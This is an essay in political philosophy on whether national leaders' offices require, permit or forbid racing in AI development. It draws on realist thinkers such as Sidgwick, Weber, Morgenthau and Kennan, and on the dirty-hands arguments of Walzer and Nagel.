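# The Role Morality of National Leaders in the AI Race

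## The choice leaders face and the meaning of role morality

A head of government can speed up or slow down a country's development of artificial intelligence (AI). The leader makes that choice on behalf of the country's own citizens, but its consequences may reach everyone alive. The right choice therefore depends heavily on role morality, the set of duties and permissions that a person has because of an office or profession. On some accounts of national office, a leader must seek the largest lead over other countries that money and policy can achieve. On others, the office merely allows a leader to run risks with the whole world's safety, or allows the leader to give up part of a lead to make people abroad safer. On still others, the leader has no right to run such risks at all.

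### Levers and rivals

National leaders can influence the AI race by funding research, data centres and military systems. They can require companies to test models before release, or let them release models sooner without that requirement. They can also set rules for how well companies must guard their models, since a rival that steals a model benefits from it without paying to develop it. Leaders can use export controls to withhold chips and other technology from competitors, and they can sign treaties that limit their own country in exchange for limits on the other side.

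A national leader can restrict a rival's access to AI and reach an agreement with that rival in the same month. The United States already bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reported a November rule meant to close a way around the ban by requiring overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia and some other countries to identify their end users. Later that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, though according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side explained how this would work. The two governments had already agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China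 agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

No leader can work out alone how far caution would set their country back, because that also depends on what the rival decides. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that countries may have to trade progress in AI against safety measures that slow it down, particularly if they believe that other countries are not taking similar measures. Experts also disagree about whether slower means safer, so even a leader who wanted only safety would have to take a view on that. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the dangerous period is the one before very capable AI arrives, when each government has to guess what the other can do, so a faster and more open race might be steadier.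 Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thinks speed is itself the problem because it leads companies and countries to cut corners.

### What the race is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans in nearly all cognitive work, though definitions vary somewhat. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) requires AGI to match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or field mice.

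Governments care about reaching AGI first partly because AI can help to build better AI. If each generation of systems speeds up work on the next, a lead of a few months could grow into a very large one. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, defines as enough technological and other superiority "to achieve complete world domination". It is disputed whether AGI would give anyone such a lead, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt it.

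Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases in which regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly, and they report that experts disagree widely about how likely it is. Some find it implausible, while others consider human extinction a real possibility.

Racing means letting the goal of getting ahead of rivals drive AI policy and accepting some loss of safety as a result. A government can spend heavily on its AI laboratories without racing, provided it would hold back a dangerous system even while a competitor pressed on. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a racing government by two priorities: avoiding rules that would slow its own developers, and slowing other countries' developers.

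### Who carries the risk

Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers in an AI race between the United States and China: a country may lose the race, the race may lead to war, or humanity may lose control of AI. These dangers affect different people. If a country loses, much of the harm falls on its own citizens, whose government took the risk on their behalf. A war between nuclear powers would harm people well beyond the two countries, and loss of control would affect people in every country.

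Outsiders, meaning people who are not citizens or residents of the leader's state, would also have reason to fear a race that went to plan. A decisive strategic advantage is by definition power over other people, so even if the winning country's AI did everything its makers wanted, the rest of the world would depend on that country's goodwill.

Democratic citizens who dislike the gamble can try to vote the leader out, but people in Peru or Kenya cannot, and they often have no say in the rival government either. The subjects of an autocracy are not much better placed, which raises an awkward question about whose agent an autocrat is. The risk to foreigners is a political version of what economists call an externality, a harm that falls on someone outside the transaction. A leader could serve every voter faithfully and still ignore most of the people at risk. Whether that would be a moral failure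 depends on the duties of the office.

### How a role changes what a person ought to do

Pogge (2006) explained role morality as the idea that people in some social roles may properly disregard considerations that would otherwise weigh heavily, and must give great weight to others that an ordinary person could ignore.

The standard example of role morality is the defence lawyer. Russell (2025), in *Balancing, Shielding, Filtering*, describes the case of Robert Garrow, whom police in upstate New York caught in 1973 after he had murdered a camper. Garrow told his lawyers, Frank Armani and Francis Belge, that he had also killed two other teenagers, and where he had hidden their bodies. The lawyers went into the woods and confirmed this. They kept the secret for months while the police investigated and the victims' parents appealed to Armani for information. When the facts came out, the lawyers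 received hate mail and death threats, but much of the legal profession admired them. Anyone else who knew where the bodies were would surely have had a duty to speak, but Russell thinks, with some discomfort, that the lawyers had to stay silent.

Parenthood is a more familiar role. Parents must look after their own children first, and they may pay for piano lessons with money that would do more good for a poorer child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* treats this duty to one's own children as the least questioned example of a special obligation, which a person owes only to some people. It contrasts such obligations with natural duties, which everyone owes to everyone, like the duty to warn a stranger that their drink is poisoned.

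A role's requirements don't always create moral duties. The commandant of a Nazi concentration camp had a role with clear requirements, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they gave him no moral reason to follow them. Philosophers have therefore looked for a further condition that a role must meet, such as that people would judge it good or reasonable on reflection.

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler also set out two general objections to special obligations. The first is that people should not have extra duties they never agreed to take on. National leaders can hardly make this objection, because they sought the job. The second is that outsiders should not get less because of a relationship they have no part in. A common reply is that special obligations add to what a person owes and take nothing away from anybody else. This reply works well enough for something like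 piano lessons, but much less well when favouring insiders means exposing outsiders to danger.

Philosophers disagree about how a role affects what its holder ought to do, and the disagreement matters for leaders. Russell distinguishes three models. On the balancing model, a role adds moral reasons to the ones everyone has. A president would have extra reasons to help Americans, and would have to weigh them against all the usual reasons not to endanger foreigners. On the shielding model, a legitimate role has its own moral code and blocks all outside considerations, so foreigners would matter only as far as the code includes them. Russell prefers a filtering model, on which a role excludes some considerations but not others. A president might then have to ignore the profits of foreign firms but still count foreign lives. The difficulty on this model is mostly in working out which considerations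 the role excludes.

Russell's best example in support of filtering comes from Canada. In 2007 Linda Keen, the head of the country's nuclear safety regulator, refused to let the reactor at Chalk River restart without emergency generators for its cooling pumps. The reactor made isotopes for cancer treatment and medical scans, and hospitals were running short of them. Keen held that her office allowed her to consider only nuclear safety. Parliament overruled her, and Russell thinks both did the right thing. In his view, Keen could keep to a narrow mandate because elected representatives could weigh everything else. He adds that the case might look different if Parliament had been unable to act.

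A defence lawyer can set aside some people's interests partly because a prosecutor and a judge are there to consider them. Heads of government in an AI race have less of this kind of backing, since there is no world parliament to consider the interests they leave out. This does not show that leaders must weigh everyone's interests equally, but it removes one of the better reasons for letting an office-holder ignore some of them.

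### Duties, permissions and prohibitions

The claim that an office allows an act is easily confused with the claim that it demands the act, but the two need different support. If Russell is right, Armani's role gave him a duty to keep the secret, and he could not have revealed it out of kindness without betraying his client.

A role can also permit an act without requiring it, which leaves the person in the role free to choose. Russell's example is the fictional tobacco lobbyist in the film *Thank You for Smoking*, whose job allows him to set aside worries about public health but does not oblige him to use every trick he knows. Because he could do the job differently, others can fairly criticise how he does it. Similarly, a leader whose office permitted a dangerous policy but did not require it would need to defend the choice by more than saying it was within their rights. Some philosophers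 doubt that roles can create even permissions of this kind. Arthur Applbaum, whom Russell discusses at length, argues that institutions ordinarily cannot make it permissible to do what would otherwise be wrong.

Some prohibitions apply whatever a person's role. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a soldier whose officer orders him to take a tradesman's van. The soldier may have good reason to obey even if the order is a mistake, but he must refuse if the officer orders him to torture the tradesman. Similarly, parents may coach their child for an exam but may not poison the child's competitors. The hard question for AI policy is whether exposing the whole world to a risk of catastrophe is more like taking the van or torturing the tradesman. It has some features of each, because the harm would be enormous but is only possible, and nobody intends it.

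### Four views of the leader's office

Four positions on the leader's choice follow from these distinctions. The duty-to-race view holds that office requires a leader to seek the largest national AI advantage possible. On the risk-permission view, office permits but does not require a leader to accept risks to the whole world for national advantage. The restraint-permission view holds that a leader may give up some national advantage for international safety. On the duty-to-restrain view, a leader must give up advantage when pursuing it puts others at grave risk.

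| View | May the leader accept grave risks to the world for a national lead? | May the leader give up some of the lead for international safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Duty-to-race | Yes, and must if the lead depends on it | No |
| Risk-permission | Yes | Yes |
| Restraint-permission | Leaves this open | Yes |
| Duty-to-restrain | No | Yes, and must if the lead puts others at grave risk |

The two permission views can both be true. Together they give leaders discretion, so a president who raced and a president who held back would both be acting within the office. The risk-permission view more or less implies the other, because if nobody has to accept a danger to the world for the sake of a lead, a leader may decline to and give up that part of the lead. The duty-to-restrain view also implies that restraint is permissible, at least where the risks are grave, because nobody can have a duty to do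 what is forbidden. Only the duty-to-race view rules restraint out. A critic can defeat it by showing that leaders may sometimes hold back for the sake of outsiders, without having to show that they must.

The sharper conflict is between permission to take the risk and a duty to avoid it. Someone could accept both by saying that holding office permits leaders to expose the world to small risks but not grave ones. That view needs a threshold between the two, and nuclear safety has a rough one. Keen put the chance of a major failure at Chalk River at one in a thousand, a thousand times what international standards tolerate. AI has no threshold this definite, and Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet offer robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid specific harmful behaviours.

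A leader who holds the duty-to-race view can still support safety rules that protect the lead, or sign a treaty that slows the rival more than the home country, since neither gives up any advantage. The view also differs from the claim that racing is in the national interest, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out to refute. A race could benefit a country even if its leader had no right to enter it. The duty follows from the national interest only if holding office requires a leader to pursue that interest however much doing so harms other people. This premise is a moral one, so facts about AI cannot establish it.

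### The leader and the private citizen

Private citizens also face the question of how far they should favour their compatriots, and philosophers have written a good deal about it, often with the world's poorest people in mind. The leader's question differs in two ways, which have opposite implications. First, citizens who send their savings abroad give away their own money, while a leader who gives up a national lead gives up something that belongs to millions of other people, some of whom would object. This suggests that leaders have less freedom to be generous than citizens do. Second, a citizen is usually deciding whom to help, while a leader in an AI race may be deciding whom to endanger. Many people who think they may leave a stranger unaided would not think they may risk the stranger's life to benefit a compatriot.

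So answering the citizen's question does not settle the leader's. A person might give nationality no weight in private life and still believe that a prime minister must put the nation first, much as Armani owed Garrow no secrecy until he became Garrow's lawyer. The arguments about what a leader's office requires follow in chronological order, beginning with the political realists, who judged foreign policy by national interest and power.

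## The statesman as agent of the nation in realist thought, 1898 to 1985

Political realists treat prudence as the statesman's chief virtue. Most of the major realist writers thought a leader has a demanding moral duty to look after the people who depend on the state, although realists have a reputation for excusing leaders from morality and some of their phrases do sound like that. Both the duty-to-race view and some good objections to it can start from this duty.

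### Whether a state may be selfish

Henry Sidgwick, a Cambridge philosopher who was not a realist, set out the problem clearly in *Public Morality*, an essay he read to a discussion club in 1897 and published the next year. He asked whether the morality of governments differs from private morality any more deeply than the morality of doctors differs from that of lawyers. Nobody thinks that joining a profession suspends the ordinary rules of honesty and justice, but many respectable writers, particularly in Germany, claimed something like this for statesmen. Sidgwick quoted one of the more moderate, Rümelin, who held that maintaining the state "justifies every sacrifice, and is superior to every moral rule".

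Sidgwick called this doctrine national egoism. As a utilitarian he accepted that ends justify means, but he thought the end had to be the well-being of everyone, while national egoists considered only their own nation. He also found their position harder to defend than plain selfishness. They held that citizens must sacrifice their own interests to the nation, but that neither the citizens nor the nation owed anything similar to the rest of mankind. Sidgwick could not conceive of an ethical argument that would support both claims. Drawing on history, he warned that a government allowed to do anything for the nation will soon do anything to stay in power. AI makes this warning more pressing, since systems that let a government dominate its rivals would presumably also help it dominate its own citizens.

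Sidgwick took from Thomas Hobbes the idea that people's duty to keep moral rules depends on a reasonable expectation that others will keep them. An individual protected by the police may be able to respond to wrongs with restraint, but a state has no such protection. A government that faces a habitual treaty-breaker may therefore be wary of its own promises to that state, and it may strike first if it reasonably thinks an attack is imminent. But Sidgwick thought deceit or a broken promise was fully justified only if the other side behaved similarly and the need was urgent. Without urgent need, copying a rival's bad behaviour was only excusable, because each copy lowers the standard for everyone. By this test, a leader who has caught a rival cheating on an AI safety agreement may stop relying on it, but is not free to be reckless in general.

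Sidgwick also considered the argument that governments are like trustees, who may not take risks with other people's interests that a high-minded person would take with their own. He thought it had some force, but only within a very narrow range, because trustees must still be just. The argument therefore applies mainly to acts of generosity, such as a military intervention that would require large sacrifices for the sake of strangers. Even then, he thought, public support could make it right for a government to run a risk that would otherwise be wrong.

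The trustee argument counts against slowing down AI if doing so is a gift to foreigners that voters have not approved. But a trustee may not endanger other people to enrich the trust, so the argument does not apply if slowing down is simply a way to avoid endangering foreigners. Much of the disagreement about a leader's duties is about which description is right.

### Answering for consequences

The German sociologist Max Weber, in *Politics as a Vocation*, a lecture published in 1919, contrasted two ways of being moral. People who follow an ethic of conviction (also translated as an "ethic of ultimate ends") do what is right and leave the results to God. People who follow an ethic of responsibility hold themselves answerable, whatever their intentions, for the results they could foresee, including those that come about through other people's ordinary failings.

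Weber thought that politicians could not simply follow the gospel, because the decisive means of politics is violence. The Sermon on the Mount tells people not to resist evil by force, but Weber held that a politician must resist it by force or else be responsible for its victory. By this standard, leaders in the AI race are responsible for the foreseeable results of either pausing or racing. A leader who pauses on principle while a more ruthless government continues might keep a clear conscience while others suffer the consequences. If an American speed-up predictably provokes a Chinese one, and leaves both countries less time to make their systems safe, the American leader bears some of the blame.

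Weber allowed that the politician's cause might be humanitarian or religious rather than national, and considered the choice a matter of faith. His ethic of responsibility therefore does not include national partiality (giving the interests of one's own citizens more weight than the similar interests of outsiders), and a realist has to add it separately.

Weber was scathing about politicians who worship power for its own sake, and he distrusted promises that one last use of force would make force unnecessary. German officers, he recalled, had told their men before every offensive that it would be the last and would bring victory and peace, but the war had repeatedly continued. People who expect a decisive strategic advantage in AI to end the competition for good have a similar hope, though they could be right.

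Weber denied that any ethics could supply a formula for how much danger a good purpose can justify. Towards the end of the lecture he also softened his contrast between the two ethics, concluding that they supplement each other. A mature politician who feels the weight of consequences may still reach a point of saying "Here I stand; I can do no other". A responsible leader can therefore refuse some things outright. Michael Walzer and Thomas Nagel returned to this tension in the 1970s debate about dirty hands.

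### The moral standing of the national interest

The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr gave realists a reason to expect little from nations by arguing, in *Moral Man and Immoral Society*, that groups are more selfish than their members. Patriotism makes this worse, in his view, because it turns the unselfishness of individuals into the selfishness of the nation. The political scientist Arnold Wolfers, in *Statesmanship and Moral Choice* (1949), noted that Niebuhr later put more emphasis on the contest for power in all human life. Niebuhr's account helps explain why people find national egoism natural even though Sidgwick could find no argument for it, but it does not justify that egoism. If anything, it should make leaders suspicious of the praise they get for putting the nation first.

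Hans Morgenthau, a German émigré who became the best-known American realist, went further and gave the national interest a moral standing of its own. *Six Principles of Political Realism* argues that individuals may insist on justice even if the world perishes, but a state has no right to do so in the name of the people in its care. A leader who put a principle before the nation's survival would be sacrificing other people's lives to keep a clear conscience.

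E-International Relations' *A Moral Vindication of Morgenthau's Classical Realism* (2015) explains that Morgenthau made the survival of the state the statesman's basic responsibility, but opposed the Machiavellian separation of politics from morality. He was therefore not a national egoist of the kind Sidgwick attacked. He considered prudence, the weighing of likely consequences, the supreme virtue in politics. Another E-International Relations essay quotes his view that a good foreign policy "minimises risks and maximises benefits".

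His idea of the national interest was also broader than the phrase suggests. Beardsworth (2017), in *Towards a Critical Concept of the Statesperson*, finds five layers in it. The most basic is the physical survival of the country and its people, followed by their political and cultural identity. A nation must defend these in ways compatible with other nations' interests, and a more powerful nation has more responsibility for world order. Finally, when technology makes national self-defence futile, the national interest itself requires governments to give up some sovereignty.

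Morgenthau, thinking of nuclear weapons, wrote in 1958 that pursuing interests in national terms was "incompatible with modern technology, which requires supranational political organization". Beardsworth thinks Morgenthau never worked out how a leader could act on this. During the early Cold War, the Soviet Union would not give up the sovereignty this required, and the United States wanted to remove the nuclear danger while keeping its advantage. An American president who wants AI to be safe but also wants the United States to lead in it might have the same difficulty.

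Morgenthau (1980), in *The Reality of the National Interest*, insisted that the national interest is an objective fact about which people can be right or wrong. He also warned that special interests pass off their own aims as the nation's. AI companies that would profit from lighter rules or larger subsidies have an obvious motive to do this. By contrast, the political scientist Joseph Nye, writing for Project Syndicate in 2020, thought it trivial to say that states try to act in their national interest, since what matters is how leaders choose to define it.

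Some realists thought leaders had very little choice. On this view, when a state has only one way to survive, moral criticism is pointless because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Nicholas Spykman, whom Wolfers quotes, concluded that statesmen may care about justice, fairness and tolerance only as far as these do not interfere with the pursuit of power. Wolfers traced such bleak conclusions to the belief that international politics is essentially a struggle for survival. He thought leaders usually have more choice than this, and quoted Winston Churchill on how many wars patience and goodwill had averted.

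Wolfers argued that decisions made out of necessity are still open to moral judgement, even when the danger is real. A statesman who calls a risk of war necessary has decided that some extra security is worth that risk. Wolfers favoured what he called a non-perfectionist ethic, in which leaders choose the best course open to them, even if none is good. A president who says there is no choice but to race has therefore made a moral judgement about which risks are worth taking for security, and should be ready to defend it.

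### Kennan's argument from agency

George Kennan, the American diplomat behind the Cold War policy of containing the Soviet Union, gave the plainest statement of the idea that a leader acts for others. He had criticised American foreign policy in 1951 as too moralistic, and some readers took him to be recommending an immoral one. Kennan (1985), in *Morality and Foreign Policy*, was his reply. Its central argument runs roughly as follows:

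1. Foreign policy is the conduct of governments, whose moral obligations differ from those of individuals.
2. A government is an agent and not a principal: it acts for someone else. Its first obligation is to the interests of the society it represents, and not to the moral impulses of some of that society's members.
3. Those interests are basically military security, the integrity of political life and the well-being of the people. Any nation has these needs, and they are neither good nor bad.
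4. Anyone who takes on the work of governing accepts that it is right for the state to be sovereign and for its people to have these things.
5. A government therefore needs no moral justification for acting on these needs, and deserves no moral reproach for it.

The second premise is attractive because a national lead is not the president's to give away. Legal scholars have since developed this idea using fiduciary law, which governs people who hold power over the interests of others. But Kennan wrote of a government's "primary obligation", which leaves room for other obligations that could limit its pursuit of a lead.

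The weakest step is from the third premise to the conclusion. A need can be morally neutral even when the means of meeting it are not. Hunger is neither good nor bad, but a hungry person who takes someone else's food still has to justify doing so. Likewise, a nation's need for security does not settle what dangers its government may create for other people.

### What Kennan required of governments

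Kennan immediately added that this argument holds only if a government conceives of national security "reasonably, not extravagantly". In a nuclear age no country can be completely safe, and its safety depends on its rivals' intentions as well as their weapons. A government must also accept that other countries' security needs are as legitimate as its own. A government that fails to meet either condition is open to the moral reproach it would normally escape.

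Kennan's conditions are demanding when applied to AI. A government that seeks a decisive strategic advantage wants something close to absolute security, which would leave its rival only as safe as the winner chose to allow. It is hard to see how such a policy could treat the rival's needs as equally legitimate. A policy of staying strong enough to avoid domination could meet the conditions much more easily. The American ban on selling the most advanced AI chips to China is a harder case. The conditions don't forbid it, but the US government would have to accept that China has as much reason to fear American AI as the United States has to fear Chinese AI, and would presumably be willing to discuss limits on its own systems.

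Kennan also thought a government could accept a disadvantage for moral reasons. In the late 1940s he had favoured building an American capacity for secret operations, in response to Stalin's. By 1985 he regretted it, because such operations conflicted with American traditions and standards. He allowed for rare exceptions, but wanted the country to give up secret operations as a regular practice, even if that made its enemies harder to fight. "It is a limitation with which we shall have to live," he wrote. This is a version of the restraint-permission view, although Kennan was defending his country's character more than the interests of outsiders.

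More generally, he thought a government could best act morally in foreign policy through its own conduct, which it had the power to change, and mostly by avoiding harm. This fits the AI case fairly well, because a leader who declines to release a dangerous system is controlling what the country does to others, not trying to reform anyone abroad.

In the article's closing pages, Kennan named two "unprecedented and supreme dangers". One was any major war between great industrial powers, with or without nuclear weapons. The other was the damage that industrialisation and overpopulation were doing to the environment. He thought both were more urgent than bad government, an old problem that could wait.

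He argued first from national interest that, short of nuclear war, the worst the Soviet Union could do to Americans would be a much smaller tragedy than what would follow if governments neglected these dangers. He then argued on moral grounds that nations ought to be guardians of the earth, the only place known to be so well suited to human life. He saw something like sacrilege in staking it on "the comforts, the fears and the national rivalries of a single generation".

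Kennan's moral reason for guarding the planet is hard to reconcile with his argument about agency. If a government may not act on the moral impulses of its citizens, it is unclear on whose behalf it is acting. Kennan could reply that the same policy is in America's own interest. This works for dangers that would kill Americans along with everyone else, but less well for dangers that fall mostly on people abroad.

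Loss of control over AI would belong with Kennan's dangers if, at its worst, it would harm the nation more than anything the nation's rival might do. A realist who thinks loss of control very unlikely could still put the rival first. But on Kennan's reasoning, the realist would have to compare the two dangers rather than assume that the rival is always the greater one.

### An advocate without a court

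Kennan supported his second premise by comparing governments with lawyers and doctors, who have no business inserting themselves into the consciences of the people they serve. The comparison with lawyers is more useful because lawyers also act against people. Ethics Unwrapped's *Canceling Lawyers and Role Morality* describes how lawyers who are attacked for representing terrible clients appeal to values such as the client's dignity and the adversary system's contribution to individual liberty, a defence that relies on the system around them.

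In *Ethics for Adversaries*, Applbaum (2000) examines defences of this kind and distinguishes two problems. One is how advocates can be entitled to ignore good moral reasons, such as the danger of setting a guilty client free. The other is how they can be entitled to harm people in ways that would be wrong for anyone else.

The usual answer to the problem of ignored reasons is that one-sided people can produce a balanced result, as opposing lawyers may do in court. Applbaum accepts that this could be true of some institutions, but says that anyone who uses the argument must specify the mechanism and show that its conditions hold. The strongest version of the argument is that it is best for everyone to be partisan. A more modest version is that if some people are partisan, it is best that everyone is. The weakest is only that the institution neutralises the damage partisans do.

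States have no judge over them, as lawyers do. The realist's nearest substitute is the balance of power, in which each state's pursuit of its own interests keeps the others from dominating. This might excuse much ordinary rivalry, but it is a poor excuse for an AI race. A government that seeks a decisive strategic advantage is trying to escape the balance, so it can hardly cite the balance in its defence. We also have no reason to expect a balance of power to prevent loss of control over AI. Opposing lawyers' excesses can offset each other because the lawyers argue for opposite outcomes, but governments in a race both push for faster development, so their excesses add up.

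The modest version of the argument is more plausible. It holds that if China races, it might be best for the world that the United States races too, so that neither can dominate everyone else. Whether this is true depends on how the danger of domination compares with the danger of an accident, which game theorists have since tried to model. Even if it is true, on Applbaum's view the good of a system does not determine what each person in it may do. A society may benefit from containing many conflicting beliefs, for example, but this gives nobody a reason to adopt a false one.

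Applbaum addresses the problem of harm by imagining two countries. In Badland, people cheat and poison one another for their own gain. In neighbouring Roland, everyone appoints a trustee to look after their interests, and the trustees cheat and poison the same sorts of victims. The people of Roland are proud of their virtue because each acts faithfully for someone else. Applbaum replies that a promise to wrong a third person has no moral force, so a contract killer cannot justify a killing by appealing to the contract.

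Kennan's argument faces a serious difficulty, because a principal cannot give an agent a permission that the principal does not have. If Americans would wrong people in Kenya by putting them in grave danger to gain an advantage for the United States, it would still be wrong if they elected a president to do it for them. The president's role as an agent explains why the president attends to Americans first, but not what Americans and their president may together do to Kenyans.

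A realist could drop the comparison with lawyers and argue from Hobbes instead. Without a court, a statesman loses the lawyer's excuse for being one-sided, but a threatened state also has nobody else to rely on. This second point is a better foundation for realism. As Sidgwick saw, though, it supports only a wider right of self-protection, and a country can protect itself without holding the largest lead it can get.

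### Realist advice in an AI race

Several realist premises support the duty-to-race view. A government's first obligation is to its own people, who live in a world with no higher authority to protect them, and their safety depends on national power. If AI becomes the main source of power, a leader who lets a rival get ahead may fail in that obligation. But these premises require only enough power to be safe. A duty to seek the largest possible advantage would also require something like Spykman's rule that other values must never interfere with the pursuit of power, and Morgenthau and Kennan both rejected anything so simple.

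Other parts of realism favour prudence. Morgenthau wanted policies that kept risks low, Weber expected politicians to foresee how others would react, and Kennan regarded complete security as a dangerous illusion. A leader who followed them might still spend heavily on AI, protect its secrets and withhold chips from a rival, while bargaining with that rival over the systems that frightened both of them. Beardsworth, with problems such as climate change and nuclear weapons in mind, argues that statecraft should include taking the political risk of redefining the national interest where it can coincide with the global one. Prudence of this kind protects outsiders mainly when they share a danger with the leader's own citizens, and protects them less from a gamble whose harm would fall mostly abroad.

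The realist's best reply to the advocates of restraint is that a leader who loses the contest can protect no one. A country dominated by a rival cannot keep its citizens safe, enforce a treaty or insist that anyone test dangerous systems. If the rival is more careless, restraint at home could leave even foreigners worse off. This is a serious argument because it makes national strength a condition for fulfilling any other duty, including duties to foreigners.

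This reply is strongest if losing the race would be final. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that AGI would give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, and a country that came second could still protect its people if it kept its nuclear deterrent and had capable AI of its own. But a leader who won by building a system that nobody could control could not protect anyone. The reply therefore gives leaders reason to fear both defeat and loss of control, and to compare how likely they are. At most, it justifies seeking a lead large enough to avoid defeat.

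A leader in Beijing is equally entitled to use the same reasoning, and Washington would have to admit this if it accepted Kennan's demand for equal legitimacy. If both leaders act on it, each gives the other more reason to fear defeat. A realist who takes this danger seriously has good reason to seek terms under which neither country has to fear losing, and to stay strong in case the other side refuses them.

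## Dirty hands and supreme emergency, from 1973

Kennan held that a government deserves no moral reproach for reasonably defending its people's basic interests. Some philosophers during the Vietnam War thought a leader could make the right decision and still deserve reproach for it. Borrowing a phrase from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre, they said a leader has dirty hands when doing what is best overall requires committing a real moral wrong. If this can happen, a president could admit that racing wrongs people abroad and still claim the country has to race.

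### The politician with scruples

In *Political Action*, the American political theorist Michael Walzer (1973) gave two examples of dirty hands. In the first, a candidate can win an important election only by promising a dishonest local party boss the contracts for building schools. Walzer thought supporters who understood the stakes would hope the candidate made the deal, and would trust him with it because he hated doing it.

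In the second example, a politician wins office by promising to end a colonial war. He flies to the colony for peace talks and finds a bombing campaign under way in the capital. Officials ask him to authorise the torture of a captured rebel leader, who probably knows which apartment buildings contain bombs set to explode within a day. The politician believes that torture is always wrong, and said so throughout his election campaign, but he gives the order.

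Walzer thought the politician could be right to give the order and still be guilty of a moral crime. He contrasted the politician with Saint Augustine's soldier, who grieves over killing in a just war but has done nothing wrong. In Walzer's view, the politician should believe he is guilty and be willing to bear the guilt.

Anyone can get dirty hands, but Walzer thought politicians were especially likely to. They act in other people's names while serving their own ambition, they rule over those people, and they use violence. A politician who always refuses to get dirty hands may also fail in the duties of the office, which include responsibility for how things turn out. This is close to Weber's ethic of responsibility, but Weber left the penalty for wrongdoing to the leader's own conscience, while Walzer wanted society to have some say in it.

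### Costs, luck and guilt

Utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, mostly deny that anyone can have dirty hands. In their view, the saved lives outweigh the rebel's suffering, even though that suffering is great, so the politician who caused it has done nothing wrong. Some utilitarians add that guilt is useful, because leaders who feel guilty about breaking moral rules will not break them too readily. Walzer replied that people feel guilty because they believe they are guilty. A leader who accepted the utilitarian explanation would have no reason to believe this and would probably stop feeling guilty.

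Walzer illustrated the point with the practice of loading some of a firing squad's rifles with blanks, so that nobody knows who fired a fatal shot. He saw no harm in this if it comforts people who think the execution is right. But a man who believed the prisoner was innocent, and took part for some other reason, should get no comfort from it. Leaders in an AI race can each comfort themselves in a similar way, by hoping that any disaster will come from somebody else's system.

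Success does not remove the guilt either. The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty suggested that a leader who does something terrible is justified if the expected good follows and a criminal if it does not. Walzer answered that the victims might forgive the leader but history cannot, and that the anxiety of a gambler "is of no great moral interest". By this reasoning, a president who wrongly exposed the world to an AI disaster would have wronged people in Kenya even if the disaster never came.

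Having dirty hands is also different from being exempt from morality, because a leader with dirty hands still has something to answer for. The historian E. H. Carr described the realist view that no ethical standards apply between states. The Australian philosopher C. A. J. Coady, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, separates the claim that morality is relevant to every decision from the claim that it overrides all other reasons wherever it is relevant. Carr's realist rejects the first claim. People who believe in dirty hands accept it and may reject only the second. Or they may think that one part of morality, such as concern for consequences, sometimes overrides another, such as respect for rights.

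Walzer admitted that there is rarely anyone to make leaders answer for such wrongs. He was drawn to Albert Camus's play about Russian assassins who accept execution as punishment for killing, because it at least makes people imagine a penalty that fits the crime. The philosopher Stephen de Wijze, whose work Coady discusses, argues that leaders and citizens both owe the victims restitution, perhaps paid for by higher taxes. A government that endangered foreigners in an AI race might then owe them a share of the benefits or help in protecting themselves, though nobody would be left to compensate if the race ended in human extinction.

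### What office changes and what it leaves alone

Walzer's argument explains why leaders may have to do wrong, but gives little guidance on how far holding office changes what counts as wrong. Thomas Nagel took up that question in *Ruthlessness in Public Life* (1978). He noticed that the public holds officials to strict standards about money and sex, and in exchange leaves them very free in how they use their power. Robert McNamara, for example, was one of the officials Nagel held responsible for the more murderous policies of the Vietnam War, yet he had gone on to run the World Bank. Nagel thought the exchange rested on an illusion, but he also thought that holding office changes some of a person's duties.

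Nagel's account begins with the obligation people accept when they take office. They agree to serve a particular function, and often a particular group, which reduces their right to act on other considerations. A judge, for example, may not decide a case by asking what would be best for mankind. Nagel compared accepting such a duty to setting aside part of a limited supply of time, power and energy for a special purpose. Officials should perhaps use the powers of their office mainly for the people it serves.

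An official's duty to the country determines whom the official should help, but it does not weaken the prohibitions on harming everyone else. Like Applbaum, Nagel thought that a contract to kill creates no duty to carry it out. He also thought that parents cannot commit themselves to serving their own children in complete disregard of other people. A secretary of defence has the power to kill thousands only because of the office, but Nagel denied that duties to the country are the only limits on using that power.

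Obligation could not explain everything, because governments rightly do things that private citizens may not. A poor man who takes a rich man's wallet at gunpoint is a robber, but a government may tax the rich man and give the money to the poor one. It may also conscript people to fight. Nagel explained this by saying that morality includes a concern with what will happen and a concern with what one is doing. The second concern is very strong in private life. Public institutions may give more weight to results because they exist to produce them on a large scale and they act impersonally. They must also treat the people they govern more impartially than a private person would have to.

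How much ruthlessness is acceptable therefore depends on the institution. A legislature can concentrate on results partly because courts protect individuals from it. Officials who forget about the courts may think public morality has no limits, when other people are responsible for enforcing its limits. Some limits apply to every official. For example, an official ordered to take part in a war of unjust aggression should refuse.

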